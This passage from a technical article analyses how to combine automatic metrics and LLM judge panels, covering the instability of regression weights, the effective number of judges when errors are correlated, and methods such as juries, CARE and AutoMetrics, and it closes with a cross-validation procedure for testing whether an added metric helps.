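| 0.30 | 0.732 | 0.52 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 0.682 | 0.40 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 0.623 | 0.21 | 180 |
| 0.90 | 0.607 | 0.11 | 600 |
| 0.95 | 0.601 | 0.04 | 4,900 |

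For Tiwari's two judges, the best weighted sum would reach 0.358, compared with 0.340 for the better judge alone.

A positive partial correlation doesn't prove that metric 2 measures a quality that metric 1 misses. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives an example of two variables with the same signal and independent noise. Averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2, so the second variable helps although it looks redundant. In a variant where the noise in the two variables is almost perfectly correlated, the second variable adds nothing.

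### Why the weights can't be trusted

When two metrics nearly coincide, the data can show that their sum predicts the ratings but not how to divide the credit between them. For standardised scores, the best weights are

$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_{1H}-r_{12}r_{2H}}{1-r_{12}^2}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{r_{2H}-r_{12}r_{1H}}{1-r_{12}^2}$$

If metrics 1 and 2 correlate with human ratings at 0.60 and 0.58, and with each other at 0.95, their standardized regression weights are 0.50 and 0.10. If metric 2's correlation with human ratings were 0.62 in another sample, the weights would change to 0.11 and 0.51. A difference of 0.04 is well within sampling error for 100 answers, but it has a large effect because the formula for the weights divides by 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. With 100 answers, the 95% interval for metric 2's weight runs from −0.41 to 0.62. If the metrics correlated with each other at 0.50, it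 would run from 0.20 to 0.54.

The predictions change far less than the weights do, and predictions made with the two sets of weights would correlate at about 0.98. A combined score can therefore be usable even when its weights don't show which metric matters more, and a metric with a small weight may be as good as the one with the large weight.

### When the difference between near-duplicates is useful

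Occasionally the small difference between two similar metrics helps predict human ratings. Suppose the metrics correlate at 0.95 with each other, but at 0.60 and 0.50 with human ratings. The best prediction gives metric 1 a weight of 1.28 and metric 2 a weight of −0.72, and *R* is 0.641. Metric 2 helps more here than the metric with a correlation of 0.58 did, despite its lower correlation with human ratings, because subtracting it removes something the two metrics share and people don't care about.

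ROUGE-L could behave this way, because its basic form doesn't depend on the length of the answer and its F1 form does. A large gap between the two scores means the answer has a lot of extra words. If people dislike padding, the gap helps predict their ratings.

Such gains are fragile. When two metrics correlate at 0.95, the difference between their standardised scores has only a tenth of the variance of either score. If random variation between runs makes up 5% of each judge's variance, the whole difference could be noise. A large negative weight on a near-duplicate therefore needs confirming on new answers before anyone relies on it.

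### What averaging can achieve

Most panels use a plain average instead of fitted weights. Suppose *k* metrics each correlate with people at $r_{MH}$ and with one another at $r_{MM}$. Averaging their standardised scores leaves the covariance with the human ratings at $r_{MH}$ and reduces the variance of the score from 1 to $(1+(k-1)r_{MM})/k$. The average therefore correlates with people at

$$r_{\text{average}} = r_{MH}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r_{MM}}}$$

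As *k* grows, this approaches $r_{MH}/\sqrt{r_{MM}}$. The first column of results below is for the surface-heavy metrics of the two-factor example, and the other two show the same metric–human correlation with less similar metrics:

| Number of metrics averaged | Metric–metric 0.845 | Metric–metric 0.5 | Metric–metric 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.364 | 0.407 |
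| 5 | 0.337 | 0.407 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.340 | 0.425 | 0.595 |
| No limit | 0.343 | 0.445 | 0.704 |

Averaging metrics reduces the noise specific to each one but keeps everything they share, including any common bias toward polished prose. An average of fifty metrics of the first kind would do no better than 0.343.

Panels of real LLM judges can gain more than that. For task quality, the formula gives a correlation of 0.53 between the average of Mukherjee and colleagues' five judges and one person's ratings, compared with 0.418 for a single judge and 0.474 for another person. For linguistic acceptability, the average would reach only 0.30, below the human–human correlation of 0.357.

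### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel of strong models gains from its size. The nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people had labelled every pair. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its label differed from the majority label of those 100 people.

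The relevant correlation here is between the judges' *errors*. Two excellent judges can give highly correlated scores because both follow quality, and still make unrelated mistakes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

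The formula for the effective number of judges comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey samples. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel of nine was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and an unlimited number with the same error correlation would be equivalent to 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

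All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, at 0.603.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for pairs on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. Kohli then simulated judges that had these error rates but voted independently, and their majority was right on 94.0% of the pairs.

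More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed little of that 22-point gap. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy and also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Across four datasets, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between majority voting and independent voting. A third method, which chose weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another. Kohli left it out of the 11% figure because it was unstable, as weights fitted to similar judges tend to be.

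The results held up on other datasets:

| Dataset | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering on MNLI lowered the effective number to 1.94.

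#### Contested labels and hard items

Three of the four datasets test inference between short texts, and Kohli drew a third of each from the pairs on which people disagreed most. A judge is therefore marked wrong when it agrees with a large minority of the human labellers. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the most disputed third, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges.

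Human labels aren't independent by this measure either. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, and the ten were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, depending on the dataset. The draws were independent, but everyone is more likely to miss the majority label on a hard item, and that alone makes errors correlate. The judges' 2.2 to 2.5 is therefore fairly compared with about 4 to 6, not 9.

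None of the tasks involved scoring open-ended answers on a graded scale, where judges' errors might be either more or less alike. The formula also assumes that the judges have similar correlations and that their votes count equally. Unequal weights might give a better result, though finding good ones requires human ratings.

Using more and newer judges hasn't changed the figure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on items from the same three inference datasets. By Kohli's formula, the 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.68 on a set of online comments that people had marked as toxic or not.

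They also measured how well the panel's votes reproduced the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people chose one label and 30% another, a good panel would split the same way. The 32 judges' votes came as close to the human percentages as the labels of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. A panel's effective number therefore depends on what its votes are meant to reproduce.

### Panels that beat their members

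Averaging is still reasonable when nobody knows which judge is best, and in Kohli's study it took human labels to find out. The nine judges were right on 67.5% of the MNLI pairs on average and the panel on 72.0%, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by an average of 4.5 points.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, made this case with a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel decided by majority vote whether an answer contained the reference answer, and GPT-4 did the same alone. These are the values of Cohen's kappa with human verdicts:

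| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat the average of its members by 0.02 to 0.03 on each set and cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. Kohli describes this as a comparison with the average judge, but the panel also beat every member on two of the three sets. Its leads over the best member were only 0.014 and 0.004, and the paper gives no intervals for them. On the third set, HotpotQA, Haiku alone did better than the panel.

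GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was partly due to its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. If a team has one weak judge, improving its prompt may therefore help as much as adding two more judges.

Which judges are on a panel matters more than how many there are. Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges, and the panel of the most accurate judges was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members with judges ranked 15th or lower raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in all eight comparisons, because the strong judges made the same mistakes. More generally, Guyon and Elisseeff write that picking the individually best variables is usually a poor way to build a predictor when the variables are redundant.

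The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers searched thousands of panels to find the replacements, and they measured the improvement on the same 1,000 items they had used to choose them. An improvement of 0.1 to 1.1 points is 1 to 11 of those items.

### Modelling what the judges share

A plain average keeps the judges' shared biases. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove them without human ratings. They treat each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden confounders, such as a preference for long answers. The inverse of the judges' covariance matrix shows how any two judges are related once the others are held fixed. The method splits this inverse into direct links between a few pairs of judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges. It takes the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow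 it. A second version, for yes-or-no labels and preferences, separates the factors by analyzing three groups of judges together.

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 small open models as judges. On each of six datasets with numerical ratings, the first version's scores were closest to the human ratings. The paper's headline figure, an error up to 26.8% lower, is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, UltraFeedback. Relative to a plain average of the judges, the error was 9% lower on that dataset and 5% to 33% lower across the six.

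One of the two versions was the most accurate method on five of the six datasets with labels or preferences, but the two often did well on different datasets. On one set of preferences, the second version was right 69.5% of the time, a plain average 63.4%, and the first version 54.3%. Someone without human ratings would have had no sure way to know which version to use.

The method's main assumption is that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. That assumption would fail in the two-factor example, where the metrics share mostly surface features. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the quality factor when the assumption is in doubt. This wouldn't help in the example, because the metrics all weight surface features and quality in the same proportions. Their scores contain only one combined factor, which no method can split. Separating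 a bias from quality requires judges that differ in how much of the bias they have.

Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other ways of combining votes, but did not test CARE itself. The two studies used different judges, datasets and measures, so their disagreement is unresolved. CARE's small judges varied a lot in quality, which probably left more room for good weighting to improve the results.

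### Weighting metrics against a few human ratings

*AutoMetrics* uses human ratings from the start. For a new task, it has a language model write 17 candidate judges, such as one that checks a single criterion, and adds candidates from a bank of 48 published metrics. It narrows these to 30, scores the human-rated answers with them, keeps the five with the largest weights and combines those into one score.

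It uses partial least squares to avoid unstable weights. In this form, the method weights each metric in proportion to its own covariance with the human ratings. Two metrics with correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 would get nearly equal weights, however strongly they correlated with each other. If that correlation were 0.95, the combination would reach 0.598, against 0.601 for the best possible weights. But the method can't exploit a useful difference between metrics. For the pair with correlations of 0.60 and 0.50, it gives 0.56, which is worse than using the first metric alone.

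These are values of Kendall's tau with human ratings on test data, using the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge:

| Task | Best published metric | One LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

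*AutoMetrics* beat the best alternative on all five tasks, by 0.11 on product descriptions and by 0.022 or less on the others. On travel plans, a method that splits the judge's task into weighted dimensions reached 0.353. *AutoMetrics* had a tau of −0.034 on travel plans when GPT-4o mini was the judge. Its performance levelled off at about 80 human ratings.

The paper also compared, on development data, a single selected metric with a combination of five. The combination was better on three tasks, most clearly on product descriptions, where tau rose from 0.353 to 0.474. It was slightly worse on chatbot helpfulness, where tau fell from 0.393 to 0.387, and on travel plans, where it fell from 0.356 to 0.329.

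Combining many published metrics by regression can work worse than using the best one alone. On product descriptions, with 57 training examples, an earlier method that fitted decision trees to a fixed set of metrics had a tau of −0.214 on the test data, while the best published metric alone reached 0.193. Even with far more ratings, Colombo and colleagues could not predict human ratings well from 13 older metrics combined.

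### Testing the addition on unseen answers

The multiple correlation can't fall when we add a metric, as long as we compute it on the answers used to fit the weights. Suppose a metric correlates with people at 0.60 on 50 answers, and we add 20 columns of random numbers. The fitted correlation will rise to about 0.79. An added metric has to prove itself on answers that played no part in choosing or weighting it:

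1. Divide the human-rated questions into five parts, keeping all the answers to one question together. Use four parts for fitting and the fifth for testing, and rotate until each part has served as the test.

2. On the fitting parts, choose the best single metric and build two predictions of the human ratings, one from that metric alone and one that also uses the candidate. With fewer than about 100 ratings, average the standardised scores or use partial least squares instead of ordinary regression.

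3. On the test part, compare the two predictions by their correlation with people and, if the scores themselves matter, by their average squared error. Use a paired bootstrap over questions to get an interval for the gain.

4. If the metrics are LLM judges, include a second run of the first judge as a rival candidate. A new judge that adds no more than a repeat does is only averaging out the first one's random variation.

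5. Decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the extra cost, and keep the new metric only if it delivers one. When two metrics correlate at 0.95, the gain is usually too small to measure with any affordable number of ratings, and the money is better spent on rating more answers or on a judge that makes different mistakes.

6. Run the test on the kind of answers the metric will grade. A length penalty may add a lot on a mix of weak and strong systems and nothing among strong ones.
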